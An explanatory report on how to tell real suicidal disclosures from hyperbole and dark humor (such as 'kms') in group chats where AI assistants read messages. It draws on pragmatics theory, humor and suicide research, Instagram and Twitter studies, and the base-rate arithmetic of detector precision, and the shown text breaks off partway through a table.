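# Telling real crisis signals from dark humor and hyperbole in group chats

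## The problem: one phrase, several meanings, many readers

People in group chats often write about death without meaning it. "kms", short for "kill myself", tends to follow a minor mishap, such as losing a game or texting the wrong person. "kys", short for "kill yourself", is directed at someone else. It can be a rough way to say "shut up" between friends, but it is often plain abuse between strangers, especially in online games. "I'm dead" almost always means that something was funny. All three appear mainly in informal writing by teenagers and people in their twenties, on gaming servers, in video comments and in private chats with people they know well. Older people make the same joke in full words ("if this meeting runs over I'll kill myself"). Many people also use "kms" to mean "kilometres".

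Most such messages are hyperbole, meaning exaggeration that writer and readers both know to be untrue, or dark humor, meaning jokes about death or suffering, including one's own. But a person who really is thinking about suicide may type the same three letters to the same friends. Even friends who have known the writer for years sometimes misjudge which is meant. An AI assistant in the group works from the text and, usually, risk-detection software that its makers built from single posts or from messages people wrote alone to a helpline or chatbot. The whole group also reads whatever the assistant replies.

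### Ben's two messages

The running example in this report is an invented group chat between four friends, Ben, Ana, Chi and Dev, and an assistant. At 4 pm Ben writes "failed my driving test AGAIN kms" (the afternoon message), and Ana answers "LMAO". At 1:40 am he writes "lol kms fr this time, anyway you guys are great" (the night message), and nobody answers.

A filter that looks for "kms" treats the two messages alike, but a human reader probably doesn't. In the afternoon there is an obvious cause, the driving test, and a friend laughs. At night there is no such cause, the only laugh is Ben's own "lol", and the "fr" ("for real") that follows seems to take back the joke. The kind words at the end could be ordinary late-night affection or a goodbye. Ben may have been tired and fond of his friends, or he may have meant it. The assistant has to choose what to do without knowing which, and staying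 silent is one of the choices.

### What the clinical words mean

Suicidal ideation means thoughts of ending one's life, from a passive wish to be dead to an active plan. Someone who goes to bed hoping not to wake up has suicidal ideation, and so does someone who has picked a date. Self-harm means deliberately injuring oneself, whatever the purpose. A student who hurts herself for relief after family arguments, with no wish to die, is self-harming without suicidal ideation. Safety rules for chatbots often put the two under one heading, although a person can have either without the other.

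A disclosure is a message in which someone tells others, openly or indirectly, that they are suicidal or harming themselves. "I've been thinking about suicide" is an open disclosure. If Ben meant the night message, it is an indirect one, even with the "lol". Whether it is a disclosure depends on Ben's state of mind and whether he wanted to let it show, and a reader can't see either in the text.

Clinicians have a standard way of sorting degrees of risk, the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale, which Kelly Posner and colleagues developed. It works like a ladder. For ideation the lowest rung is a wish to be dead. Above it come:

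- thoughts of killing oneself with no particular method in mind;
- thoughts that include a method, without any intention of acting;
- some intention of acting, without a worked-out plan;
- a plan together with the intention to carry it out.

The scale then covers behavior separately, with questions about preparations, attempts that the person or somebody else stopped, and actual attempts. It treats self-injury without any wish to die as a different category.

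This ladder is hard to apply to a group chat because it depends on questions. An interviewer asks whether the person has wished to be dead, then whether they have thought of killing themselves, and moves further up depending on the answers. Nobody has asked Ben anything. His afternoon message would sit on the second rung if taken literally, but it isn't on the ladder at all if it was a figure of speech. The night message is harder to place. "This time" might hint at intention, which would put the message two rungs higher, or it might only mean that the evening was worse than the afternoon.

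### What the detector words mean

A detector is a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) or a language model used to decide whether a message signals self-harm or suicide risk. Many detectors produce a score between 0 and 1, which their operators treat as the estimated probability of a real disclosure. The threshold is the score above which the assistant acts. Suppose a detector gives the afternoon message 0.3 and the night message 0.55. With the threshold at 0.5, the assistant responds only to the night message. At 0.2 it responds to both, and at 0.7 it responds to neither.

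The assistant can make two errors. If Ben was just annoyed about his test and the assistant posts a crisis message under Ana's "LMAO", that is a false positive, because the assistant has treated a joke or exaggeration as a crisis. Ana, Chi and Dev see the message too, so the error is public. If Ben meant what he wrote at 1:40 am and the assistant says nothing or joins in with a joke, that is a miss.

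Precision and recall measure how often a detector makes each error over many messages. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are real disclosures. Recall is the share of real disclosures that the detector flags. Take an invented batch of 5,000 group messages that contains 10 real disclosures, and a detector that flags 40 messages, 8 of them real:

- precision is 8 out of 40, or 20 percent;
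- recall is 8 out of 10, or 80 percent.

If a lower threshold makes the detector flag 150 messages and catch 9 of the 10, recall rises to 90 percent and precision falls to 6 percent. The detector misses one fewer message, but the number of false positives rises from 32 to 141. Whether that is a good trade depends on how each kind of error affects the people involved. A good figure for one measure is little evidence of a good figure for the other, since a detector that flagged every message would have perfect recall regardless of its precision.

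### How assistants come to be in group chats

An assistant can take part in a group chat in one of two ways. A member can call it by name, in which case it typically receives and answers only that message. Or it can join the chat like any other member and read everything. Much of what follows depends on this difference, because an assistant that receives only the messages addressed to it never sees either of Ben's.

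On the big messaging apps, the older arrangement is for users to call a chatbot by name. In April 2023 Snap let Snapchat users mention its chatbot, My AI, in conversations with friends and ask it a question for the group, according to Snap's *SPS 2023* (2023). A Snap privacy page still covered such conversations in August 2025. Meta AI, the general chatbot in Meta's apps, works similarly. According to a 2024 Instagram help page, the question and the answer both appear in the chat, where everyone can read them, and Meta AI reads only messages that tag it. Gulf News' *WhatsApp* reported the same limit for Messenger and Meta's other apps.

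On WhatsApp, encryption reinforces that limit. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, Meta's AI can't read everybody's private chats, despite a viral post claiming it could. If someone in a group types @Meta AI and asks something, that exchange loses its end-to-end encryption, which lets only the participants read a message, but the rest of the chat keeps it. The large exception is when a member chooses the "Summarize" feature, which passes the text of the chat through Meta's servers, though Meta says it cannot view the content. A summarizer would therefore process the night message even though nobody had tagged an assistant.

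Members can also shut the assistant out by turning on WhatsApp's Advanced Chat Privacy setting, which disables some Meta AI features in a chat. By default, any participant can do this. The setting may explain some complaints from September 2026. The News International's *Is WhatsApp quietly removing Meta AI from groups?* (2026) collected posts from users whose @Meta AI tags had stopped working in groups. Meta had not confirmed any change, and WhatsApp's help pages still listed the feature, so the reports are weak evidence that Meta was removing it.

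Assistants that read the whole conversation arrived later. Continua, a company founded by former Google employee David Petrou, began offering one in the summer of 2025. Axios' *ChatGPT slides into our group chats* (2025) described how users add the bot's phone number to a group text or its username to a Discord chat, so friends don't have to move to a new app. According to BetaNews' *Continua is an AI assistant that joins your group chats*, the bot reads the chat and stores details to turn casual conversation into checklists and calendar invitations.

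OpenAI did the opposite and let users bring friends into a chat with the assistant. OpenAI's *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025) announced the feature on November 13 as a pilot in Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan. A week later, OpenAI said it was extending the feature worldwide to logged-in users on its free and personal paid plans. Members could share an invitation link with up to twenty people. Several design choices matter for a message like Ben's.

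OpenAI said that it had taught ChatGPT to follow the conversation and decide from context when to respond and when to stay quiet. A member who wanted an answer could mention "ChatGPT" in a message. The model could also react with an emoji, which is less intrusive than a written reply. It is hard to say how well the model judged when to respond in practice. In TechRadar's *ChatGPT enters the group chat globally*, a reviewer's informal trials found the model fairly quiet while people discussed breakfast restaurants, apart from answering questions, and much more talkative in a partly staged debate about which film to watch. The reviewer thought that it would stay out of an argument about dinner unless someone brought it in. Ben asks no question and addresses nobody in his messages, so a model with those habits might well not have responded to either, but two chats about food and films can't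 establish that.

ChatGPT used no personal memory in groups and formed no new memories from them. This kept members' private conversations from surfacing in front of friends. It also meant that if Ben had spent the previous week telling ChatGPT in private how bad things had become, the assistant in the group would have had no access to those conversations.

If someone under 18 took part, ChatGPT automatically reduced sensitive content for everyone in the chat, and parents could turn group chats off. OpenAI's launch post gave no separate rule for what the model should do when a member of any age writes something that sounds suicidal.

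OpenAI began retiring group chats in ChatGPT on July 9, 2026, according to its help page *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT*, current in December 2026. Since then nobody has been able to create a group chat, convert an existing conversation into one or join through a link. In the UK, members of existing groups can only read them. Elsewhere, members can keep writing for as long as OpenAI leaves messaging enabled, so some of these groups may still be active. OpenAI says it is retiring the feature to simplify the product. Microsoft is also dropping its equivalent, in which several people shared one conversation with its Copilot assistant. Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about retiring Copilot features* gives August 18, 2026 as the start of a gradual closure, account by account.

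The newest products tend to serve one person at a time. Engadget's *OpenAI now lets you text your Dot agent* (2026) reported that OpenAI's Dots, which are personal agents that carry out tasks, accept text messages only from their owner. WhatsApp has been testing a way to connect outside companies' agents, but Zee News' *WhatsApp में आने वाला है बड़ा AI फीचर* (2026) reported that users will not be able to add them to groups. Reports from November 2026 conflict over whether people can use Muse, Meta's own personal agent, inside Instagram group conversations. OhMyGeek!'s *Muse ahora está en Instagram* (2026) says users can call it into them with @Muse, while TechRadar's *Meta slides Muse AI into Instagram direct messages* says users message it directly and won't find it in existing groups. Both say it summarizes group chats. By TechRadar's account, Dev could wake up, ask Muse what he had missed,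 and get a private summary that either mentions Ben's night message or leaves it out. Engadget's *Meta is bringing Muse to Instagram* adds that the older Meta AI chatbot is staying on the app.

By late 2026, the assistant people are most likely to find in an everyday group is one that waits for a tag. If Ben's group had Meta AI, it would most likely become involved when a worried friend typed "@Meta AI is Ben ok?", and it would then have only that question, not what prompted it. Assistants that read the whole conversation have lost their two biggest backers, but Continua's is designed to work this way, and anyone who runs a Discord server can add a bot that passes members' messages to a language model. The assistant in Ben's group also reads every message. It can speak without being invited, and all four friends see what it writes.

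## Hyperbole, dark humor and disclosure: how they differ and how they mix

The same words about death can be an exaggeration, a joke or a disclosure. These differ in what the writer believes and wants readers to believe, and the difference is clearest when a reader takes the words literally.

| | Does the writer believe the words? | What does the writer want readers to believe? | What happens if a reader takes the words literally? |
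|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbole | No | That the words are false and the feeling behind them is strong | The reader is mistaken, and the writer says so |
| Dark humor | Not as they stand, though the suffering behind them may be real | That death or suffering is something they can laugh about together | The joke fails, though the reader may have noticed something true |
| Disclosure | Yes, at least in substance | That the writer is suicidal or self-harming, or might be | The reader has understood |

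Ben's afternoon message is hyperbole if he doesn't want to die and expects his friends to know that. He mentions death only to show how annoying the test was. If Ana had asked whether he was safe, he probably would have said it was just an expression.

In dark humor, death or suffering is the subject of the joke. Suppose Chi has depression, her friends know it, and she writes "my brain has handed in its notice again". The message isn't literal, but the depression is real. Chi wants a laugh and would not want a helpline number. If she wrote "I keep thinking about dying", that would be a disclosure, because she would want her friends to believe her.

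A message can be both dark humor and a disclosure, since the writer might want a laugh and also want someone to notice. In every case, readers have to infer what the writer believes and wants.

### How readers get past the literal words

The philosopher Paul Grice gave the classic account of that inference. People in conversation expect each other to be truthful, relevant and reasonably brief. When a remark taken literally would break those expectations, the hearer looks for another meaning. It would be strange to announce a suicide as an afterthought to a failed driving test, so Ana takes the remark to mean "I'm fed up".

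In *Relevance Theory*, Wilson and Sperber (2004) contrast this kind of inference with the idea of language as a code, in which the sender encodes a message and the receiver decodes it with an identical copy of the code. Following Grice, they hold that words are only evidence of what the speaker intends, which the hearer combines with whatever else she knows. A filter that looks for "kms" treats it as a code with one meaning.

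Sperber and Wilson argue in *A Deflationary Account of Metaphors* that literal, loose, hyperbolic and metaphorical meanings lie on a single continuum, and that hearers interpret them all in the same way. "I'm tired", "I'm half dead" and "kms" could all describe the same evening. If they are right, the wording contains no special hyperbole signal for a detector to find.

It is doubtful that hearers try the literal meaning of a stock phrase first, though Grice's account is often taken to mean that they do. *The Roles of Familiarity and Context in Processing Chinese Xiehouyu* recorded people's brain responses to traditional Chinese two-part sayings. People reached the figurative meaning of familiar sayings as quickly and easily as the literal one, but had more trouble with less familiar sayings. Somebody who has read "kms" hundreds of times may well go straight to "I'm fed up" in the same way.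 That is convenient in the afternoon, but at 1:40 am it could mean that a friend reading the message never considers the literal meaning.

Popa-Wyatt argues in *Expressing affect with hyperbole and hyperbolic figures* that people exaggerate for emphasis. A speaker overstates how things are to stress how far they fell short of, or exceeded, what she expected. Ben expected to pass this time, and he makes the same complaint with "AGAIN" in capitals as he does with "kms".

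### Working through the afternoon message

Kao, Wu and colleagues (2014), in *Nonliteral understanding of number words*, turned this reasoning into a calculation. They worked with prices. If a friend says her electric kettle cost 10,000 dollars, most people conclude that it cost far less and that she thinks she overpaid. In the model, a listener considers each combination of a fact *s* (the real price) and a feeling *a* (whether she thinks it was too much), and scores it in the light of her words *u*:

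P(s, a | u) ∝ Σ over goals g of P(s) × P(a | s) × P(g) × S(u | s, a, g)

The sign ∝ means "in proportion to". P(s) is how likely the fact was before the speaker said anything, P(a | s) is how likely the feeling is given that fact, and P(g) is how likely she is to have a given goal. S is the chance that a speaker with that goal would choose those words for a very literal-minded listener. The goal matters most. A speaker who only wants to convey a feeling can do so with a false price, because even a literal-minded listener would conclude that she was unhappy with the price.

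The same calculation works for Ben, with invented numbers and a few simplifications. Suppose he could write either "kms" or "failed again, annoying". Before reading his message, Ana puts the chance that he is suicidal that afternoon at 1 in 1,000. If he is, he is certainly very upset. If he isn't, there is a 50 percent chance that the failed test has made him very upset. He is equally likely to want to tell his friends about his intentions or about his feelings.

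1. Ana imagines a reader who takes everything literally. From "kms", this reader would conclude that Ben wants to die and is therefore very upset. From "failed again, annoying", the reader would conclude that he doesn't want to die and would put the chance that he is very upset at 50 percent.
2. She then imagines Ben choosing his words for that reader. If he is very upset and wants to say so, "kms" works twice as well as the milder message, so he picks it two times in three. If he wants to convey his intentions and has no wish to die, he never picks it. If he does want to die, he picks it every time he wants to convey his intentions and two times in three when he wants to convey his feelings, or five times in six overall.
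3. She works backward from the message she received. In 6,000 such afternoons, Ben would be suicidal on 6 and would write "kms" on 5 of them. On the other 5,994, he would be very upset half the time, would want to convey his feelings on half of those occasions, and would choose "kms" for two thirds of them. That makes 999 afternoons.

So Ben is suicidal in 5 cases out of 1,004, or about 0.5 percent. Ana had thought there was a 50 percent chance that he was very upset. Now she is sure that he is, and nearly sure that he isn't suicidal. The chance that he is suicidal has still risen fivefold, but it was very low to begin with.

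No failed test explains the message Ben sends at night, so suppose that if he isn't suicidal, he has only a 10 percent chance of being very upset. That change alone brings the result to 2 percent. If "fr this time" also makes it 80 percent likely that he is writing about his intentions, the result rises to 5 percent. It also depends heavily on what Ana believed before she read the message. If she knew that he had been having a terrible month and started from 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000, the result would be 35 percent.

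There is good evidence that people reason roughly like this about prices. Kao and colleagues asked 120 American online workers to read short scenes in which a buyer named the price of a kettle, watch or laptop, and to judge what the item had really cost. The model's predictions matched their judgments closely, with a correlation of 0.97 (1 would be a perfect match). Without the speaker's choice of goals, the model produced only literal readings. In another experiment, 160 people judged how expensive the buyer thought the item was. For the same real price, an exaggerated figure led them to infer a stronger complaint. The model matched these judgments less closely, with a correlation of 0.78.

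Those participants had a good idea of what kettles cost, but friends have a much vaguer idea of how likely Ben is to be suicidal. The experiments also didn't test talk about death.

Language models may also handle exaggeration differently from people. *Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models* (Tsvilodub, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) compared how models and people interpret hyperbolic numbers and found striking differences. The models tested are now well over a year old, so current ones may do better.

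### Why outsiders misread a group's dark humor

Friends joke about grim things for much the same reasons they joke about anything else. *The Dark Side of Humor* lists group cohesion, integration, status and social control among humor's social functions. A grim joke may be especially good for cohesion because it is risky. Chi's line about her brain would be awkward in front of strangers, so she shows that she trusts her friends by making it, and they show she was right to when they laugh.

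Many of these jokes are ironic, and irony depends on the audience. According to Clark and Gerrig (1984), in *On the pretense theory of irony*, an ironic speaker pretends to be a foolish person talking to people who don't know any better. The speaker expects the real audience to see through the pretense and discover what the speaker thinks of such a person.

Suppose Ben has an aunt who says her life is over whenever a bus is late, and the four friends have been imitating her for years. Dev burns his dinner and writes "my life is over, tell the others". Ana, Chi and Ben recognize the impression of the aunt, but anyone else would think Dev was saying goodbye.

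A competing theory holds that Dev is mentioning the aunt's words, without asserting them, to show what he thinks of them. It predicts that irony needs an earlier remark to refer back to. *Test of the Mention Theory of Irony* (Jorgensen, Miller and Sperber, 1984) examined this prediction with a reading-comprehension test. Under both theories, a reader has to know about the aunt. An assistant that joined the chat last week doesn't, so it is close to being the uninformed audience that Dev is only pretending to address.

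Outsiders can also miss things that would worry a friend. Suppose Chi jokingly calls her depressive episodes "grey weeks", and the last one put her in hospital. If she writes "grey week incoming lol", her friends should be concerned, but a newcomer would think she was talking about the weather.

### A disclosure made as a joke

If Ben meant the night message, he would still have had a reason to add "lol", and research on bribery helps explain it.

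*The logic of indirect speech* (Pinker, Nowak and Lee, 2008) starts with a driver stopped by a police officer for running a red light. The driver wants to offer a bribe but can't tell whether the officer is corrupt. If he keeps quiet, he gets a ticket. If he openly offers money, a corrupt officer lets him go and an honest one arrests him. If he only hints, a corrupt officer lets him go, while an honest one just writes the ticket because he could never prove the offer in court.

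If a ticket costs $200, a bribe $50 and an arrest $5,000, and half of all officers are honest, an open offer costs the driver $2,525 on average and a hint costs $125. Keeping quiet costs $200. The hint has the lowest average cost because corrupt officers act on vaguer language than honest ones do. In the simplest version of the model, where both kinds of officer respond to directness in the same steady way, a hint is never the best choice.

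Lee and Pinker argue in *Rationales for Indirect Speech* that everyday conversations can have the same structure, with embarrassment or a damaged relationship as the penalty instead of arrest.

Ben doesn't know which of his friends could cope with hearing that he is suicidal. If he says nothing, nobody helps. If he tells them openly, one friend may help and another may panic or start avoiding him, and he can't take it back. If he jokes about it, a friend who is ready to listen can ask what is wrong, and the others can laugh. If anybody reacts badly, he can say "relax, I was kidding".

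Pinker and colleagues add that a speaker can test the reaction in stages. Their driver first remarks on the beautiful morning, then says he admires the police, and only later wonders aloud about avoiding the paperwork. Ben's two messages could follow the same pattern. His "kms" in the afternoon got a laugh. At night he went further with "fr this time", then backed off with "you guys are great".

The comparison fails if nobody takes the hint. A corrupt officer in the model always understands a clear enough hint, but Ben's friends may be asleep or may have read "kms" too often to notice it. If they miss it, Ben gets no more help than if he had kept quiet. He may even be worse off, because he might conclude that they understood and didn't care.

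A hint can be useful even when everyone understands it. In another example from Pinker and colleagues, Harry invites Sally up to see his etchings and she declines. Both know what he meant, but Sally can't be sure that Harry knows she understood, so they can carry on as friends. A blunt proposition would have created common knowledge, meaning each would know, know that the other knew, and so on. In the same way, Ana and Dev could each suspect that Ben was serious without knowing that the other suspected it, and both could act the next morning as though nothing had happened. Outside readers have even less information, so the same deniability keeps them from telling whether Ben was serious.

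All this is an extrapolation. Pinker and colleagues wrote about bribes, threats and sexual advances, and they offered a model with testable predictions, not data on how people disclose suicidal thoughts. Ben may not have planned anything, since people soften painful statements with "lol" out of habit. He may also have been joking to stop his friends from asking questions, which is nearly the opposite of testing their reaction.

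### "It's a joke, so there's no risk"

Friends, moderators and software designers can all be tempted to dismiss the night message with an argument that has three premises: the message is a joke, people don't mean what they joke about, and someone who doesn't mean this message isn't suicidal.

A reader doesn't know whether the night message is a joke. The "lol" is weak evidence, since adding it takes Ben no effort.

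People can mean what they joke about. In Chi's example, her depression is real, and the joke works only because her friends know that. Under the bribery model, people also have a motive to say true things jokingly, which is strongest when those things are hardest to say.

Even if Ben was only joking, he could still be suicidal. Someone who has been thinking about death for weeks can fail a driving test and write "kms" as an ordinary exaggeration, as he would have a year earlier. The afternoon message would then be hyperbole by every test in the table.

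A message that looks like a joke is less likely to be a disclosure than a plain statement such as "I've been thinking about suicide." How much less likely depends partly on whether people who joke a lot are less likely to be suicidal, and psychologists have some data on that.

### Humor and suicidal ideation

Researchers often measure humor with the Humor Styles Questionnaire, which distinguishes four styles. Affiliative humor amuses people and brings them closer. Self-enhancing humor helps a person stay cheerful under stress. Aggressive humor puts others down, and self-defeating humor gets laughs at the joker's own expense. *Cognitive Distortions, Humor Styles, and Depression* notes that people may also use self-defeating humor to avoid dealing with a problem.

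Drake and Sears (2023), in *Do humour styles moderate the association between hopelessness and suicide ideation?*, analyzed answers from 424 adults in the United States and Canada and 168 students at a Canadian university. Everyone completed the humor questionnaire and four items about suicidal thoughts in the past two weeks. People who made more jokes at their own expense tended to report more suicidal ideation, with a correlation of .37 among the adults and .39 among the students. Self-defeating humor therefore accounted for about 15 percent of the variation in ideation scores. Among the students, hopelessness correlated more strongly with ideation, at .54.

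Drake and Sears recruited about 60 percent of the adult sample from people who had reported recent thoughts of self-harm in a screening survey, so the adult figures may not hold for adults in general.

Lee, Chiang and colleagues (2020), in *Influence of humor expression on suicidal ideation among adolescents*, found a similar pattern in 1,551 junior high school students in Taiwan. About 30 percent said they had thought of ending their lives at least occasionally in the past month. In the researchers' statistical model, self-deprecating humor had a total effect of +0.42 on suicidal ideation, though the size of this effect isn't directly comparable to a correlation. About three quarters of the effect ran through mood. Students who put themselves down for laughs were more depressed and had fewer positive feelings, and both were associated with more suicidal thoughts. Witty replies had an effect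 of −0.30.

Findings on other kinds of humor are much less consistent. Affiliative humor was associated with less suicidal ideation among Drake and Sears's adults (−.43) but had no relationship with it among their students (.00). Drake and Sears summarize earlier studies of college students by Tucker and colleagues, which found that affiliative humor weakened the link between ideation and feeling like a burden or an outsider. Drake and Sears looked for a similar buffering effect against hopelessness and found none in either sample.

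Humor at other people's expense went with more suicidal ideation in the adults (.23) but less in the Taiwanese teenagers (−0.22). Some supposedly healthy humor also went with more ideation. Physical clowning had an effect of +0.18 in Taiwan, contrary to the researchers' prediction. Among the most hopeless adults in Drake and Sears's sample, those who used more self-enhancing humor reported more suicidal ideation. Differences in age, country and questionnaire may explain some of these conflicts, but the studies can't show which.

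The link with self-deprecating humor appears in all three samples, which makes it the most reliable result here. It is evidence against the idea that people who joke about themselves are safe. But it is little help in judging any one message, because the studies measured a general habit of joking at one's own expense, and most such jokes have nothing to do with suicide. Participants also answered questions only once, so the studies can't show whether the joking makes people feel worse or whether people who already feel bad joke more.

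Research on memes is closer to the subject of suicide jokes, but it is weaker. *FigSIM* (Chen, Carrotte and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a dataset of suicide memes, cites earlier work suggesting that such memes can help people cope but can also hide distress, upset viewers or dull their reactions to suicide.

*Mental health memes*, a 2022 review, reports benefits from these memes but also describes several studies that found harm. In one, people were more sensitive to suicidal thoughts, anxiety and disordered eating after looking at such memes, though not to depression. No one in that study saw a different kind of meme for comparison, so something else about the session could have caused the change. Another study found that adults without psychiatric difficulties felt somewhat worse after seeing depressive memes than after seeing neutral pictures. The result was only just statistically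 significant (p = 0.045), and these adults had less to gain from a joke about depression than people with such difficulties.

Dark humor can also help someone cope while hiding their distress. Ben might post a meme about wanting to die and feel better for an hour because his friends laughed. But if Ana laughed too, she would have less reason to ask him how he was.

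## How often the words are serious, and what that does to an alarm

Most messages like Ben's are exaggeration or jokes, but an assistant's makers need to know what share are serious. If one "kms" in ten is serious, an assistant that responds to the messages most likely to be serious will often be right, but if only one in a thousand is, almost all its responses will interrupt jokes.

Ali, Qadir and colleagues (2024) give the most useful count for private chats in *I'm gonna KMS*. They read Instagram messages donated by 151 people in the United States, aged 13 to 21.

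### What young people wrote on Instagram

The messages came from a larger project. Between 2020 and mid-2022, 195 people downloaded their Instagram histories and donated 32,055 conversations to it. *Unfiltered* (2025), which draws on the same donations, reports a total of more than seven million messages.

Ali and colleagues searched the conversations for words such as "die", "suicide", "kms" and "kys". They added conversations that participants or research assistants had marked as self-injury, for a total of 5,001. Two researchers then discarded about three quarters of these as irrelevant, for example because the search had matched the "die" in "buddies". That left 1,224 conversations, 354 of them group chats and 870 between two people.

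Some conversations had gone on for years, so the researchers divided them into 2,019 "sub-conversations". Each begins when someone mentions suicide or self-harm, literally or figuratively, and ends when the subject changes. The exchange about Ben's driving test would probably be one sub-conversation and his night message another.

| What the sub-conversation contained | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
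| Exaggeration | 1,209 | 60% |
| Jokes directly about killing or harming oneself | 50 | 2% |
| General talk, such as prevention campaigns or TV dramas | 158 | 8% |
| Personal experience: imminent risk | 203 | 10% |
| Personal experience: bullying, threats and blackmail | 140 | 7% |
| Personal experience: checking on someone known to have struggled | 43 | 2% |
| Personal experience: the past, including recovery | 74 | 4% |
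| Other people's suicidal thoughts or self-harm | 142 | 7% |

Ali and colleagues summarize this as 70 percent using the language without personal risk, 23 percent about personal experience and 7 percent about other people. The 70 percent includes the general talk, which is mostly neither joke nor exaggeration. Without the general talk, the figure is 62 percent.

The 23 percent covers more than disclosures. It also includes people describing how a bully had told them to die, and threats such as "send me the answers or i'll kms", which may not have been serious. The imminent-risk group is the closest match to disclosures that need a response now. It includes people who said, for instance, that they had recently harmed themselves or planned to die by suicide. This group made up one in ten sub-conversations, while about six in ten were exaggeration or jokes.

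The researchers also sorted the exaggerations by what had set them off.

| Trigger | Number | Share of exaggerations | Typical occasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frustration | 373 | 31% | A slow website, boredom, a silly typing error |
| Social stress | 270 | 22% | A crush, or having to deal with someone they disliked |
| School or work | 228 | 19% | Homework, exams, long shifts |
| Something they had watched or heard | 180 | 15% | A funny video |
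| Physical discomfort | 90 | 7% | A headache, lack of sleep |
| Joy | 68 | 6% | A present, a puppy |

Ben's afternoon message belongs in the top row, next to one from a 17-year-old who wrote "KMS KMS KMS" after sending somebody the wrong emoticon. Her friend told her the other person didn't care.

An obvious trigger makes exaggeration more likely, but how much more depends on the trigger. People rarely disclose suicidal thoughts because of a puppy, but the imminent-risk disclosures often described partners, friends or family who had left the writer feeling unlovable. A detector that learned to dismiss any "kms" about a relationship would therefore miss some real disclosures.

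### Most participants had both kinds of talk

Ali and colleagues also found that, of the 151 participants, 40 had only hyperbole and humor in their conversations, 13 had only serious content, and 98 had both.

So a group's members can't be divided into those who joke and those who are at risk. If an assistant ignored "kms" from anyone who had used such language jokingly before, it would ignore it from 138 people in this sample, including 98 of the 111 whose conversations contained something serious. If Ben has written "kms" about every bad day for three years, that explains why his friends don't react to it, but it doesn't show that he is safe tonight.

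The figure of 98 probably overstates how many people both joked and disclosed, because it counts what appeared in participants' conversations, much of which other people wrote. Some of the 98 may have made the jokes themselves but received the disclosures from someone else. The imminent-risk disclosures that Ali and colleagues quote come from both participants and the people they were chatting with. *Seeing Is Not Knowing* (2026) reports that in a separate set of Instagram messages donated by 80 young people, participants wrote only 31.6 percent of the messages.

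Participants averaged 8 relevant conversations each, but one had 84, and those with more conversations had more chances to show both kinds of talk. Even so, these numbers provide no evidence for the rule about ignoring jokers, which would need strong evidence.

### How far the Instagram figures apply

The project accepted only people who had been in at least two conversations that made them or someone else feel uncomfortable or unsafe. Those conversations didn't have to be about suicide, but Ali and colleagues acknowledge that their participants may have had more unsafe interactions than young people in general. The share of serious talk in an ordinary group of friends could well be lower than one in ten.

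The sample was also 71 percent female, about half the participants identified as LGBTQ+, and all were English speakers in the United States. The messages are more than four years old, and slang changes quickly. A search for "unalive", now a familiar euphemism, found nothing.

The counts in the tables also combine group chats with one-on-one conversations, so they can't show whether people disclose less often when several friends are reading. Some people do disclose in groups. In one group chat, two members told each other about their urges to self-harm, and members of support groups announced how long they had gone without hurting themselves.

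The researchers' labels may also differ from what the writers meant. The researchers could read the surrounding messages rather than judge a single post, but they were outsiders to every friendship. When the donation project asked participants to mark their own unsafe conversations, participants marked 12 as self-injury, while the research assistants marked 394. Ali and colleagues suggest that young people may find such talk more ordinary than adults imagine. Participants may also have skipped some conversations because reviewing years of messages is tedious.

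### An older count from Twitter

A larger but cruder count is now mainly of historical interest. For *Multi-class machine classification of suicide-related communication on Twitter*, Burnap, Colombo and colleagues (2017) collected tweets from February 2014 to January 2015 that contained any of 62 phrases, such as "kill myself" and "don't want to exist". They kept those that seemed to come from England or whose posters had chosen the London time zone, which left 1,884,248 tweets.

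A classifier labeled 48 percent of the messages as flippant references to suicide, typically prompted by something like a bad television program or a shop running out of someone's favorite crisps. It labeled 5.7 percent as possible suicidal intent and put 35.4 percent in none of its categories. The rest were mainly news reports, offers of support and memorials.

That is about eight flippant tweets for each one showing possible intent, close to the six to one on Instagram, but the resemblance may be a coincidence. The tweets were public, limited to 140 characters, and labeled one at a time by a program trained on 816 tweets that paid online workers had sorted. The workers found possible intent in 13 percent of those and flippancy in 30 percent. The researchers drew a fifth of their original sample from searches for the names of people who had recently died, and they dropped tweets on which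 the workers disagreed. Choices like these can change a base rate considerably.

A base rate can also change from week to week. When the actor Robin Williams died in August 2014, the number of tweets that the classifier labeled suicidal rose along with news reports and tributes. An assistant tuned during a quiet month might receive a different mix of messages after a widely reported death.

### Why OpenAI's figure is a different kind of number

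OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* still relied on that estimate in August 2026. If ChatGPT has 900 million users, that is about 1.35 million people a week.

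OpenAI's 0.15 percent can't be compared directly with the 10 percent from Instagram because they are shares of different groups. OpenAI's figure is a share of all users, most of whom were asking about recipes, code or homework, while the Instagram figure is a share of sub-conversations that already contained language about suicide or self-harm.

The share of users who write something suicidal doesn't determine the share of messages that are serious. Suppose 10,000 people each send 100 messages in a week, and 15 of them, or 0.15 percent, write something suicidal. If each of the 15 sends one such message, 15 messages in a million are serious. If each sends 40, the number rises to 600 in a million. The base rate for a detector that checks single messages would be 40 times higher in the second case, even though the same number of people are in trouble.

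OpenAI did publish a rate per message, 0.05 percent, but unlike the rate per user, it includes implicit indicators as well as explicit ones, and suicidal ideation as well as intent. Dividing one rate by the other therefore wouldn't give the number of serious messages each person sent. OpenAI also warned that its estimates might change significantly, because the conversations are so rare that a small difference in measurement has a large effect.

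Neither rate would necessarily hold in a group chat, because people may tell a chatbot things they hide from everyone else. NPR reported on a 29-year-old woman who wrote to ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts in the months before she died. Her parents, best friend and therapist did not know she was suicidal.

### What the base rate does to precision

The base rate has the same role for a detector as Ana's starting belief had when she read Ben's afternoon message. With a base rate *b*, a recall *R* and a share *F* of jokes that the detector wrongly flags:

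precision = (R × b) / (R × b + F × (1 − b))

The top line is the real disclosures that the detector catches. The bottom line adds the jokes that it flags by mistake.

Suppose an assistant picks out 1,000 messages because they contain words like "kms" and passes them to a detector. Assume the detector catches 80 percent of real disclosures and flags 5 percent of jokes.

| | If 10% are serious | If 1% are serious |
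|---|---|---|
| Real disclosures | 100 | 10 |
| Disclosures caught | 80 | 8 |
| Disclosures missed | 20 | 2 |
| Jokes | 900 | 990 |
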